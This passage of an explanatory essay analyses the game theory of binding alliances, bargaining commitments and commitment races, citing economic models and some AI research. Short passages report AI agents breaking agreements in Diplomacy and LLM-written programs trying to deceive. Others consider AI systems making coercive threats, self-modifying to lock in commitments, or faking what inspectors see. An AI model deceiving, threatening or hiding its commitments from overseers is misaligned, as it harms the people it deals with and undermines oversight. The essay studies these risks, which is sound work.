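If the pact were irrevocable and kept the shares at 44, 44 and 0 for ever, the present value of the guards' cost would be 240 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. Forbidding new members would not be enough to keep the shares fixed, because A and B could leave the pact untouched and pay C 4 a year, under a separate treaty, to renounce the prize. The pact would have to forbid that treaty as well.

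### Why consent can lead to a full agreement

Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, studied where this kind of renegotiation ends. In their model, the parties receive income while they negotiate, and an agreement stays in force until all its signatories consent to change it. Ray specifies that a change requires the approval of anyone who would join or leave a coalition, and of anyone whose share its members want to alter. But a party can't veto an alliance between others, even one that makes it poorer.

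This last rule does not matter when a coalition's worth does not depend on how outsiders organise themselves. The three powers fit this case, since a pair earns 88 and a power on its own earns nothing. In such cases nobody's income can change without their consent, so each party's expected lifetime income can rise but never fall. Because there is only so much to share, it cannot rise without limit, and the process must eventually settle.

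Bargaining should not settle at a wasteful arrangement. If the powers were stuck at 44, 44 and 0, any of them could propose 48, 48 and 4 without risk, because the existing agreement would continue if anyone refused.

The argument has one gap, which Ray illustrates with four parties. They have formed two pairs that earn 1 each, while all four together could earn 3. If everyone expects that whoever rejects a proposal will later receive the whole extra 1, someone will reject any proposal, and the pairs never merge. Ray closes the gap by assuming that the parties are benign, meaning that each prefers others to be better off when it is no worse off itself. A benign party would make the proposal even if it expected a refusal, because the refusal would benefit somebody and hurt nobody. Rivals who would accept a loss to keep each other poor do not meet this condition.

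Under that assumption and some technical ones, Hyndman and Ray prove that the parties end at an efficient outcome, but not that they get there quickly. Two of the powers may form a pair first because each wants protection before it deals with the third.

Ray's example of an employer and two workers shows how strong this protection can be. It applies to the prize if A is indispensable, meaning that A can take it with either B or C, but B and C cannot take it together. Without binding agreements, B and C compete to be A's partner, and neither gets more than 12 in any division in the core. With binding agreements and patient parties, A first allies with one of them, say B, and C joins later. B ends up with about as much as A, and C gets less. B can veto any later deal in which A replaces B with C, so the pact protects B from competition as well as the alliance from C.

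If that first pact could never be changed, C would be left out permanently. In Ray's model of irreversible agreements, the first pair to reach an agreement leaves the negotiations for good, and its members would rather split 88 between two than 100 among three.

### Alliances that harm outsiders

Most military alliances affect people who did not sign them. Those people cannot veto the alliances, so consent no longer guarantees a good result. Ray gives an example with three parties, P, Q and R, which he calls the failed partnership.

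| Alliance in force | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| P and Q | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| P and R | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Q and R | 0 | 10 | 10 |

P and Q are allied but now regret it, because each would earn 6 instead of 5 if they separated. R would also gain. They can end the alliance only by mutual release, a rule meant to let parties escape bad agreements. But as soon as P released Q, Q and R would form their own alliance and leave P with nothing. If P cares enough about the future, it refuses to release Q, and the alliance lasts even though all three parties would prefer that no alliance existed.

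Q and R could solve the problem by promising never to ally with each other. This commitment would differ from the one that binds P and Q because it restricts alliances that do not exist yet. Ray doubts that P could hold them to such a promise after giving up its only contract.

With four parties, the difficulty can affect every starting point. Suppose there is a fourth party, S, and all combinations not shown in the table give everyone nothing.

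| Alliances in force | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| P and Q | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| R and S | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| P and Q, R and S | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If nobody is allied, R and S gain by forming an alliance. P and Q respond by forming their own, which reduces everyone to 2. R and S then do better by dissolving theirs, which leaves only P and Q allied and gives everyone 4. P and Q can foresee that if they dissolved their alliance, they would earn 5 for a while, then perhaps 0, then 2, and finally 4 again. They do better by staying allied and earning 4, even though everyone could earn 5 without alliances.

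Ray shows that this game has no efficient equilibrium from any starting point if the parties are patient and respond only to the current situation. In the equilibrium just described, one wasteful alliance lasts forever. In another, both pairs keep forming and dissolving. Every agreement there is binding, and the parties end each one by mutual consent. So binding agreements do not necessarily stop alliances from shifting.

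The parties could do better by taking past behaviour into account. They could all remain unallied at 5 if each expected any new alliance to return them to the wasteful pattern. This threat resembles those that can hold alliances together without binding promises, so the parties would be relying on self-enforcement even though they could sign contracts.

A treaty among all four would also solve the problem if it could reproduce the best arrangement. The four could agree to remain separate and to form no new alliance without everyone's consent. Ray proves that if a universal agreement can always do at least as well as any other arrangement, then any outcome at which the parties settle is efficient. He compares such a treaty to the clauses that stop executives from joining a rival firm, which he notes usually expire after some years. When the treaty expired, R and S could form their alliance.

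*Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options* reaches a similar conclusion in a model where parties form coalitions while making both temporary and permanent decisions. An efficient equilibrium exists for very patient parties if what each can get on its own does not depend on what the others do, but if it does, every equilibrium of the kind studied may be inefficient.

### Paying to end an alliance

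Q and R would pay P to end its failed partnership with Q. P earns 5 a year from the partnership, which is worth 100 today at 5 per cent interest. If P released Q, Q would gain 5 a year and R would gain 10, so together they could easily pay P more than 100. Q and R would then form their alliance, which produces the highest total income available.

Payments can also make matters worse, as Gomes and Jehiel (2004) show in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*. Suppose that three parties earn 6 each when separate. Any two can ally, but they then earn only 5 each and the third earns nothing. Two parties might still ally so that the third will pay them to dissolve the alliance.

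Ray's working for this case shows why. Suppose the parties always return to separation once somebody has arranged the payments, and each is equally likely to make the next proposal. Let d be the average yearly value of being in the pair, counting payments, and c the value of being the outsider. The return to separation produces 18 a year in total, so

2d + c = 18.

While the alliance lasts, a member earns 5 more than the outsider, and this advantage carries over into the bargaining:

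d − c = 5.

The solution is d = 7⅔ and c = 2⅔. Since 7⅔ is more than 6, two parties who are separate gain by forming the bad alliance and waiting for the outsider's payment. Separation therefore cannot last, even though it is the only efficient arrangement.

In one of Gomes and Jehiel's examples, three parties earn 1 each when separate, but if two of them form a pair, those two earn 2 each and the outsider loses 2. When the parties are very patient, all four arrangements recur forever. Neither member of a pair can leave without the other's consent, so the alliances are binding as long as they last. But the parties cannot make commitments about their next alliance. Gomes and Jehiel show that if they could sign long-term contracts covering future moves, they would go straight to the efficient arrangement and stay there.

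The rule for changing an agreement can matter as much as the payments. Gomes and Jehiel consider three legislators who choose among four policies by majority vote. The first policy gives each of them 1.6. Each of the others gives one legislator 1.5, another 1 and the third nothing, with a different loser each time. Everybody prefers the first policy, but patient legislators do not keep it. Two of them can move to a policy that gives them a combined 0.7 less a year and leaves the third with nothing, because they expect to profit from the third's eagerness to change it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the legislators rotate among the other three policies and never return to the first. If leaving the first policy required unanimous consent, they would reach it and keep it. An alliance that lets a majority of its members rewrite its terms could likewise abandon terms that every member prefers,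 even if nobody could leave the alliance.

Gomes and Jehiel also show that patient parties reach an efficient arrangement and stay there if abandoning it requires the consent of everyone who would be harmed. A universal treaty that can be changed only by unanimous consent meets this condition. So if such a treaty is the most productive arrangement, patient parties will eventually sign it, whatever alliances existed at the start.

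The first alliance would still affect who gets what. Suppose the universal treaty had to pay A, B and C 33⅓ each every year. A and B would demand compensation for giving up their pact. Although the treaty's shares would be equal, C would have to pay A and B 14⅔ each a year, or a lump sum of 293⅓ each at 5 per cent interest, to reproduce the division of 48, 48 and 4. To pay both lump sums, C would need to have or borrow 586⅔, which is difficult for a power that currently earns nothing.

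### Agreements inside agreements

Heitzig offers the most detailed recent account of how binding agreements might grow until they include everyone. The motivating case is countries that link their carbon markets, but the structure suits the three powers well. Agreements can contain other agreements, so A and B might sign a pact first and then join C in a treaty, with their pact still in force. Heitzig distinguishes this from a treaty that three separate powers sign together, because the order of signing affects the division.

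Each time parties sign an agreement, a fixed rule determines how they share what it adds to their joint income. With equal shares, A and B first gain 44 each from their pact, and the treaty with C then gives each of the three powers 4. If all three sign at once, each gains 33⅓. The first table shows these divisions.

The outsider can end up with the most. In one of Heitzig's examples, three countries cut pollution, which benefits all of them. Each earns 2.5 without an agreement. If A and B cooperate, they earn 3 each, while C earns 4.5 because it enjoys cleaner air without doing extra work. If C then joins and they share the gain equally, A and B get 4 each and C gets 5.5. If all three had signed at once, each would have got 4.5. The first agreement still determines the division, but here it favours C. A defence pact that also protects a neighbour who contributes nothing could have the same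 effect.

A new agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers. Heitzig considers two rules for ending one. Under the strict rule, everybody in the largest agreement affected must consent. Under the loose rule, any single member of an agreement can end it. Under either rule, ending an agreement also ends every larger one that contains it. If the pact between A and B ends, their treaty with C ends too, because A and B signed it as a single party that no longer exists.

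The parties look ahead to everything that may follow a change. They make the change only if everyone whose consent it requires expects to get at least as much from it as from further negotiation. They also reject it if some of those parties could by themselves do something else that each of them prefers, including leaving things as they are. Heitzig shows that a bargaining game with proposals, amendments and a unanimous final vote leads to this behaviour.

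Heitzig proves from these assumptions that a universal agreement lasts once the parties have reached it. Under the strict rule, ending it would require everyone's consent. Since no other arrangement produces a higher total, at least one party would lose from the change and refuse.

The result also holds under the loose rule, which is more surprising. If one party ends the whole treaty, everyone returns to the situation just before they signed it, and they signed because they all preferred the treaty to that situation. A or B could instead end their inner pact, which would also end the treaty. But either could have ended the pact before the treaty existed, with the same result, and a party that preferred that result would have done so instead of signing.

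This argument depends on circumstances staying the same after the signing. If B became much stronger ten years later, it might want to end a treaty it had been glad to sign, and the loose rule would let it. Leeds and Savun found that large changes in power often precede the early end of real alliances, so this limitation is serious. Under the strict rule, the other parties could refuse to release B even if it wanted to leave.

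Heitzig's model also leaves out two of the moves that made the original alliances unstable. C cannot offer B 50 to change sides, because a rule fixes how each new agreement divides its gains. Heitzig does not analyse what happens when one member withdraws and the others continue without it. The loose rule is therefore less favourable to deserters than an ordinary treaty with an exit clause.

### Whether everyone eventually joins

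Even if a universal agreement would last, the parties may never reach it. Heitzig proves that no smaller arrangement can be permanent, except in a technical case under the loose rule where a party is exactly indifferent. So either everybody eventually joins, or the parties keep forming and dissolving smaller agreements forever.

With three parties, such a cycle is impossible. A pair can return to having no agreement only if one of its members ends the agreement. That member also consented to forming it, and cannot gain from both forming it and ending it. A and B's pact must therefore lead to a treaty with C.

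For larger numbers, Heitzig gives several conditions that guarantee a universal agreement. One is that the parties care very little about the future and each agreement benefits its signatories immediately. They then keep signing and never dissolve anything. The condition is extreme. With the payoffs of the three powers, Heitzig's formula guarantees this result only if the discount factor is below

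4 / (2 × 48 + 4) = 0.04.

For the condition to hold, a gain in the next round of talks would have to be worth less than 4 per cent of the same gain now. The three powers do not need it, because the result for three parties already covers them, but such a strict requirement would do little to help a larger group with similar stakes.

Another condition is that every party prefers its worst universal agreement to its best arrangement without one. Under the strict rule, this is enough for any number of parties and any degree of patience. The powers do not meet this condition either. A would get only 4 from a universal treaty if B and C had paired first, but it gets 44 from a pact with B. When the order of signing matters this much, everyone may agree that a universal treaty would be best for the group but disagree about when to sign it.

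No one yet knows whether four or more parties can fail to reach a universal agreement in this model. Heitzig found an example in which two pairs formed and dissolved in turn and the four never united, but it relied on an earlier definition of which moves were worth making. The current definition rules out any cycle that follows a fixed schedule. A party's prospects must return to their starting level after each full cycle, so if they ever change, they must fall at some step. Just before that step, the party would rather stay where it is, and under the rules it has some chance of doing so. Heitzig has neither constructed a cycle with random steps nor ruled one out.

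When negotiations are fast, a party loses almost nothing by spending another round outside the universal agreement, so it can be patient and hold out for a better division. Heitzig points out that automated negotiators would bring the parties closer to this case. The problem disappears if signatories share an agreement's long-run gains instead of its immediate gains, and if every agreement is worthwhile in the long run. With n parties, a universal agreement then forms in at most n − 1 steps, under either rule for ending agreements.

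These results are consistent with Ray's example with P, Q, R and S. Heitzig assumes that a universal agreement always produces the highest total and that everyone shares in the gain, while in Ray's example a coalition of all four produces nothing. Whether bound alliances would grow to include everyone therefore depends largely on whether everyone could work together productively, or at least sign a treaty to stay out of one another's way.

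### If side payments are impossible

The growth of A and B's alliance also depended on C accepting an unequal share. Suppose all three could unite only in an organisation that had to treat its members equally, and no money could change hands outside it. C would gain 33⅓ by joining, but A and B would each fall from 44 to 33⅓, so they would refuse. They would remain a pair forever and keep paying their guards, even though their pact allowed them to admit C.

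Similar difficulties arise when the parties are fighting over something they cannot divide or trade, such as a holy site, or when the party that should pay has no money and cannot borrow. Heitzig's model assumes that payments of any size are possible. Without such payments, a universal agreement would still last once it existed, but many of the reasons to expect one would no longer apply.

The failed partnership would also remain stuck, since Q and R could not compensate P. But the lack of payments would help the three parties who earn 6 each when separate. They would have no reason to form an alliance that earns its members only 5 if an outsider could not pay them to dissolve it.

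### Binding contracts between artificial agents

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Edward Hughes and colleagues (2020) tested binding contracts between AI agents in simple games where one player's gain is always a loss to the others. In one game, players take turns either giving a chip to another player or throwing it away, and whoever has the most chips at the end wins. Two players who exchange chips can beat a third, but each is tempted to accept chips and give none back.

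In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, agents that learned by trial and error did not form alliances. When pairs could sign contracts that fixed their next moves, the agents learned to exchange gifts, so a commitment lasting a single move was enough to create an alliance. Hughes and colleagues also outlined contracts covering longer periods, but their experiments mainly examined how alliances form, not whether they last.

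In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), János Kramár and colleagues studied agents playing Diplomacy, in which seven powers compete for control of Europe and depend heavily on temporary alliances. Agents that could make binding agreements about their moves in the coming turn did better than agents that could not. When agreements were not binding, agents that broke them gained an advantage over those that kept them. This advantage was much smaller when other agents punished anyone who broke an agreement.

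These agents predate today's language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs to play on their behalf. Each program could read its opponent's code. Some programs cooperated and others tried to deceive. A program bound the model that wrote it for one game, but the model could revise the program before the next.

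All three experiments concern commitments that expire quickly, and a player in a two-player game has no other possible partner. The experiments support the claim that binding contracts can create alliances between parties who would otherwise not trust each other. They do not test whether a permanent pact between two parties would expand to admit a third, or how the three would then divide the gains. The evidence on those questions is still only theoretical.

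### What each kind of agreement fixes

Only some kinds of binding agreement would stop alliances from changing. This depends mainly on who can change the agreement, and on what terms.

| Who can change the agreement | Membership | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Any member can leave alone | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| A majority can rewrite the terms, but nobody can leave | Fixed | Not fixed |
| All signatories together, when they can share the gains and do not harm outsiders | Can grow | Founders keep at least their original shares |
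| All signatories together, when they cannot share the gains | May stay fixed at a wasteful size | May stay fixed with it |
| All signatories together, when alliances harm outsiders | May stay fixed, or keep changing | Follows the membership |
| Nobody, but the terms allow new members at no cost to the founders | Can grow | Founders keep at least their original shares |
| Nobody, and the terms exclude new members and separate deals | Fixed | Fixed |

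An alliance that any member can leave may last, but the agreement doesn't guarantee that it will. Outsiders are sometimes protected because a power fears its partner too much to join it in an attack. A binding pact removes that protection, and letting the pact admit new members does not fully restore it. C gets its 4 only because A and B would lose more by guarding against C than by giving it that amount. If they could destroy C with little loss to themselves, they would have no reason to admit it.

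For C, the difference between a pact that can grow and one that is closed for ever is 4 a year, compared with 44 between joining late and being one of the first two signatories.

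## When parties would choose to bind themselves

A power that signs early may collect 44 a year instead of 4, but it gives up the freedom to leave if the alliance turns out badly. Whether it should sign depends on how likely a bad outcome is and on what the other powers will do while it waits.

### Flexibility and the fear of exclusion

Suppose A can sign an irrevocable pact with B that pays A 44 a year while their interests agree. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that their interests diverge, perhaps because B starts wars that A has to help pay for. After that, the pact pays A only 10 a year. If all three powers stay free, they keep changing partners and each averages 29⅓ a year. A's discount factor is 0.95 a year.

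Once interests have diverged, an income of 10 a year for ever is worth 10/0.05 = 200. The pact's value today, V, is this year's 44 plus the discounted value of starting next year with a pact that is either still good or worth 200:

V = 44 + 0.95 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 200).

Solving this gives signing a value of about 549. Staying free is worth 29⅓/0.05, or about 587, so A does better not to sign, even though the pact yields 50% more in every good year. A pact that ended only when interests actually diverged would be better for A than either option. After the divergence, A would be free, which is worth 587, instead of bound, which is worth 200. This raises the value of signing to about 737.

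| Arrangement | 5% yearly chance of divergence | 2% yearly chance of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable pact | 549 | 693 |
| All three stay free | 587 | 587 |
| Pact that ends only on real divergence | 737 | 799 |

An irrevocable pact is better for the parties than one they can leave if the chance that they will diverge is below about 4 per cent a year. Judging by Leeds and Savun's figures, the chance was higher than that in many historical alliances.

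The calculation assumes that everyone else stays free too. If A refuses to sign, B may sign with C, and A will have to settle for a late entrant's 4 a year, which is worth 80. Even at the 5 per cent rate, A does better to sign if it thinks the chance of B signing with C is more than about 7.5 per cent. B reasons in the same way, so the two may sign a pact that both consider worse than everyone staying free. All three could promise to make no permanent pacts, but they would need some way to bind themselves to that promise.

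A party loses less by signing if the pact allows mutual release. If divergence hurt both A and B, they could agree to end the pact. If it hurt only A, B would still earn 44 a year with the pact and only 29⅓ without it, so A would have to pay B at least 14⅔ a year for its release. A would gain 19⅓ a year by leaving, so it could make this payment and keep at most 4⅔. At best, the right to buy its way out raises the value of the pact to A from 549 to about 594.

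An exit clause that applies only when the parties' interests really diverge is worth much more, but somebody has to decide when that has happened. When C offers B 50, B gains by claiming that its interests have changed, and if nobody can check the claim, B can leave whenever it likes. C might also cause a real divergence, for example by stirring up a border dispute between A and B or by financing politicians in B who dislike the alliance. C would have much less reason to do this if the pact had no exit.

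If such interference raised the chance that the pact ends from 5 to 20 per cent a year, the pact's value would fall from 737 to about 648. That is still more than an irrevocable pact is worth if interests diverge at 5 per cent a year, but less than it is worth if they diverge at 2 per cent. The two pacts are worth the same at about 2.7 per cent.

Schelling (1956) noticed the same weakness in commitments to a bargaining position. *An Essay on Bargaining* describes a union that has staked its reputation on a particular wage. If the talks expand to include fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage, the union can retreat without openly breaking its word. Because the employer knows this, the union's pledge is less credible.

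Most real alliances nevertheless have a fixed term or conditions for ending, so governments usually seem to think flexibility is worth the risk. But they have never been able to choose a truly irrevocable pact.

### Holding out for better terms

Parties that want a permanent pact still have to agree on its terms, and the longer the terms will last, the more reason each party has to hold out for good ones. Fearon (1998) models this problem in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*.

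In the first phase of the model, two states, A and B, choose between two possible deals. One gives A a share x of the gains in each period, the other gives A a smaller share y, and B gets the rest in either case. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each waits for the other to give in. While they wait, A loses c1 in each period and B loses c2. When one gives in, they carry out the other's preferred deal in a second phase, a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A state can cheat for a while before its partner notices, but once the partner notices, neither cooperates again.

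Patience makes the second phase easier. Let r be the discount rate per period, so that a low r means a patient state. If cheating pays a per period and the breakdown of cooperation then costs c per period, a state whose share is z keeps its word when

r × (time before its partner notices) ≤ ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

Suppose a state has the worse deal, z = 0.3, with a = 1.5 and c = 0.1. If r is 0.10, it keeps the deal as long as its partner would notice cheating within 2.9 periods. If r is 0.01, it keeps the deal as long as its partner would notice within 29 periods.

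In the first phase, patience has the opposite effect. Let x be 0.7 and y be 0.3, with costs of 0.1 on each side. Holding out for one more period costs a state the 0.3 it could have had by giving in, plus 0.1, or 0.4 in all. If its rival gives in first, it gains 0.4 in every later period, which is worth 0.4/r. With r at 0.10 this prize is 4, so waiting is just worthwhile if the rival gives in at a rate of 0.4/4, or 10 per cent per period. When both states give in at that rate, the standoff lasts 5 periods on average. With r at 0.01, the prize is 40, each state gives in at a rate of only 1 per cent, and the standoff lasts 50 periods. In general,

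expected delay = (x − y) / (r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]).

Since waiting is worth the same as giving in at once, each state can expect no more than it would get by accepting the worse deal immediately, a share of 0.3. A coin toss at the start would have given each an average share of 0.5, so the contest destroys 40 per cent of the gains at both discount rates. A patient government does not consider the longer standoff any worse, but its citizens may have to live without a treaty for 50 years.

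Fearon also considers cooperation that will be useful only for a limited time. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the better deal is worth at most 3.8 more than the worse one if the gains end after ten more periods, compared with 40 if the gains last for ever. States agree sooner on average when the gains are temporary. A permanent pact may therefore be harder to reach than a temporary one, even if both sides would keep either.

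These delays depend heavily on there being only two possible deals. If A and B could propose any division and each knew how much waiting hurt the other, they would typically agree at once, however patient they were. If that information is private, whether they delay depends on the details. A state that can hold out may have to prove it by waiting, and when waiting does little harm, it must wait longer to prove it. Fearon suggests that states often consider few deals because every new offer requires agreement among ministries and interest groups at home.

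The formula also describes only some of the model's equilibria. If everyone expects A to hold out for ever, B gives in immediately. In others, one state gives in at the start with some probability, which shortens the average wait. Delay is also short when going without a deal does both states a lot of harm. If each state loses 5 a year while the deals differ by 1 a year, and r is 0.10, they have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, even in the slowest equilibrium.

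Some evidence suggests that disputes over terms are a larger obstacle in practice than fear of cheating. Fearon cites a study of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn that found little sign that fear of cheating hampered the talks. Another study he cites found that when governments coordinated their economic policies, they disagreed mainly about who should bear the costs. But states rarely negotiate seriously when they expect the other side to cheat, so a study of serious negotiations will tend to find little fear of cheating.

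### Committing to a demand

A side could end the standoff in its own favour by making itself unable to give in. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

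The seller's one other option is to offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. The third party might agree, because it wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The buyer could prevent this by betting with so many people that the seller could not reach them all. A deposit that holds an alliance together has a similar weakness if a rival can buy off its holder.

If both sides can bind themselves just by saying so, whoever speaks first wins. Schelling also supposes that they bargain by letter and each commitment binds as soon as its author signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, which leaves them committed to incompatible prices. A negotiator whom nobody can reach may have an advantage, because the other side knows that no message will deter that negotiator.

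Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that even sensible negotiators may not make the modest demands that would avoid this danger. In his model, as Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) summarise it in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, attempts to commit sometimes fail. If they fail often enough, both sides make aggressive demands that cannot both be met.

A simplified example shows why. A and B are dividing 100, and each can try to bind itself to refuse anything less than 90. An attempt works half the time. If only one side is bound, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If neither is bound, they split the 100 equally, and if both are bound, they get nothing. The average payoffs, with A's first, are as follows.

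| | B tries for 90 | B does not try |
|---|---|---|
| A tries for 90 | 37.5, 37.5 | 70, 30 |
| A does not try | 30, 70 | 50, 50 |

Each side does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, as long as attempts work less than 80 per cent of the time. Both therefore try, and improving the device from 50 to 79 per cent reliability would raise the risk of deadlock from 25 to 62 per cent. Above 80 per cent, a side that expects the other to try does better to hold back, so there is an equilibrium in which only one side tries. If a demand could leave the other side with nothing, both would be tempted to try at any reliability below 100 per cent.

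The damage also depends on how long commitments last. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, model commitments that wear off at random. Negotiators begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement only after one side's commitment wears off. The terms are more equal when commitments wear off faster.

Miettinen and Perea (2015) studied very short commitments in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*. Two sides take turns making offers, each can bind itself for one round at a time, and they agree immediately. Without commitments, and with a discount factor of 0.95, the side that makes the first offer would get about 51 per cent in a long negotiation. When commitments cost almost nothing, the side that responds gets that share instead. So although A needs B's promise of loyalty to be permanent, it would be dangerous for B's demands to be permanent, and a device that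 can make promises permanent could probably make demands permanent too.

Other models give more reason for hope. In Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, negotiators can back down but lose something by doing so, and their demands determine how strongly they are committed. Negotiators who know each other well agree at once. The model represents familiarity by assuming that they will not stick to a plan if both would gain by renegotiating it.

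The number of parties matters too. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, three or more players can each declare, at the start of a round, the least they will accept. Each declaration binds with a fixed probability, and then a randomly chosen player makes a proposal. If everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium with delay, and efficient equilibria exist only if commitments are reliable enough and the players few enough. If a proposal can pass without unanimous agreement, no equilibrium of the kind studied has delay. A player who demands too much risks exclusion, because the proposer can win another player's vote by offering less.

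A pact between two of A, B and C needs only two signatures, while a treaty among all three needs everyone's. In this model, a pair should therefore form quickly, and the full treaty is more likely to stall. That makes it more likely that A and B ally first and C joins later on poor terms. However, commitments in the model last only one round, and the model leaves out any harm a pair might do to the third player.

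People in the laboratory are less aggressive than these theories predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs divide 12 euros. The proposer made one final offer, and if the pair failed to agree, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing. When responders could commit beforehand to a minimum, a purely selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, but most committed to about half. When both players could commit at the same time, they kept even closer to an equal split. In later rounds almost none of their deals failed, while offers made without commitments still failed fairly often.

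The result shows that the power to commit need not lead to deadlock when both sides recognise the same fair division. An equal split is obvious when two students divide 12 euros, but states with different histories, populations and military strength may find no division as obvious.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo extends the worry about simultaneous demands to advanced AI in *The Commitment Races problem*. The essay considers agents that choose actions solely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give way, and will itself give way to credible threats unless its reputation matters enough for it to resist. Whoever commits first can therefore control how the others behave. This leads to a commitment race, in which each agent tries to bind itself before the others do and before it has thought things through, even though all of them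 would gain by learning more before anyone committed.

An agent acts second, in Kokotajlo's sense, if it learns or works out what another has committed to before it has settled its own policy, regardless of clock time. Two AI systems that have never met could be in a race to commit first if each can predict the other's reasoning.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide, early on, to punish anybody who demands more than a fair share. Years later they meet and find that they defined fairness differently. For example, suppose A and B have 100 to divide, but B cannot use more than 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which here means 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. That maximum is 100 for A and 50 for B, so A gets 66⅔ and B gets 33⅓. If A has bound itself to the second rule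 and B to the first, their demands add up to 116⅔. Each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share, and they go to war even though neither wanted more than it thought fair.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might not see this coming, because the race rewards them for committing before they are intelligent enough to do so. People rarely make devastating threats today, but he gives three reasons why AI systems might differ. A person cannot take on a lifelong obsession at will, whereas an AI system might do so by editing its own code. It might also be able to prove that it had, and its victims might be less able to retaliate.

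These replies assume that parties can easily prove they have committed. Schelling pointed out that a party needlessly loses flexibility if it makes a commitment the other side cannot see. If AI systems remain hard to read, or can fake what they show to inspectors, they will gain little by committing early and the race will be slower. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, but thinks the stakes justify studying it.

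### Ways to slow the race

A party can protect itself by making its commitment conditional. For example, A could promise to demand 90 unless B has already committed. The commitment folk theorem suggests how much conditional commitments can achieve when each side can read the other's. But A has to know which kinds of commitment B might make, and both have to agree on who committed first.

*Boomerang*, an essay written with advice from researchers on the problem, proposes a procedure to settle this. Its example is the game of chicken, in which Alice and Bob drive towards each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. Alice commits to drive straight. A second later, before he has heard about her commitment, Bob commits to do the same.

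Under the proposed rules, a public register records when each commitment arrives, and none becomes binding until a fixed period has passed. Before the period ends, each driver decides whether to keep the commitment and submits the decision encrypted, so that nobody can read it early or change it later. Only the driver whose commitment arrived second may make the decision depend on the other driver's. Bob, who was second, can therefore choose to withdraw his commitment if Alice keeps hers. Alice knows this and keeps her commitment, so Bob swerves and they avoid the crash.

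The delay also gives them time to find a better deal. Bob could offer that, if Alice stops, he will stop too, publicly admit that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. He would then lose 1 instead of 20, and she would gain 11 instead of 10. Another rule lets Alice make her withdrawal conditional on Bob keeping this promise.

A commenter on the essay objected that a driver who expects to be first would rather make an ordinary commitment that binds at once. The author replied that Alice loses nothing by waiting, because her decision becomes final before Bob's. But this holds only if Bob also uses the register, because if he can bind himself elsewhere during the waiting period, his commitment will take effect before hers. The essay therefore requires commitments on the register to be much easier to make or more credible than any others, and concedes that getting everyone to adopt it is probably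 the hardest part.

Another proposal changes how the parties make decisions. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best before it learns the facts of its situation, and follows that policy whatever it learns later. If refusing to yield to threats is a good policy in general, the agent will refuse even when yielding would be better in a particular case. Others then have less reason to threaten it, and it has no reason to avoid learning what they have committed to.

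Critics reply that this moves the race to an earlier stage. *The Commitment Races problem* compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which agents may rush to do while they know very little. Given the drivers' payoffs, an agent who thinks more than 73 per cent of opponents will give way will prefer a policy of never swerving to one of always swerving. If Alice and Bob both start out believing that 80 per cent will give way, both commit to never swerving, and they crash even if each learns in time that the other has done the same. A more careful policy would allow for opponents like themselves, but no agent can foresee every case before it starts learning.

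Defenders suggest a firm but flexible policy. Each party first looks for a division that both consider fair. If that fails, it resists just enough to make the other's excess demand unprofitable. In the dispute over 100, B thinks A deserves 50, but A demands 66⅔. B could accept with a probability of 74 per cent. A would then average a little over 49, less than if it had asked for 50, and they would fight about one time in four instead of every time. This works only if B makes its policy known in advance and A can change its demand.

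In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement, that does not require the parties to agree on what is fair. It is a change to the way they will bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, however the bargaining would have gone without it. Suppose A and B agree before negotiating that, if talks fail, they will hold a lottery with the same odds as the war they would have fought. If the war would have done 10 units of damage to each of them, the lottery leaves each 10 units better off than fighting. If the talks succeed, the agreement has no effect.

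However, A may hold out longer once failure does less harm. To prevent this, each side can appoint a representative, perhaps an AI system, that negotiates exactly as if failure still meant war. Each side must then verify that the other's representative does this. Several improvements may also be possible, each dividing the gains from avoiding war differently, which gives the parties something new to bargain over. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on such questions in April 2026.

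### Deals made before anyone knows who will be powerful

Parties may agree more easily before they know which positions they will occupy. Before any of the three powers has found a partner, each has a two in three chance of ending up with 48 a year and a one in three chance of ending up with 4. The average is 33⅓, which an equal treaty would guarantee each of them, so a power that cares only about its average income has no reason to prefer the treaty. But if each doubling of income matters equally to a power, the gamble is worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 21 a year, and it will sign. Once A and B have found each other, both expect 48 and will refuse the treaty.

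Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States and China. Suppose each now controls 10 units of resources, and advanced AI will let one of them take 10,000 while the other keeps 1. If the odds are even and each country values every doubling of its resources equally, the gamble is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the future resources equally would give each 5,000.

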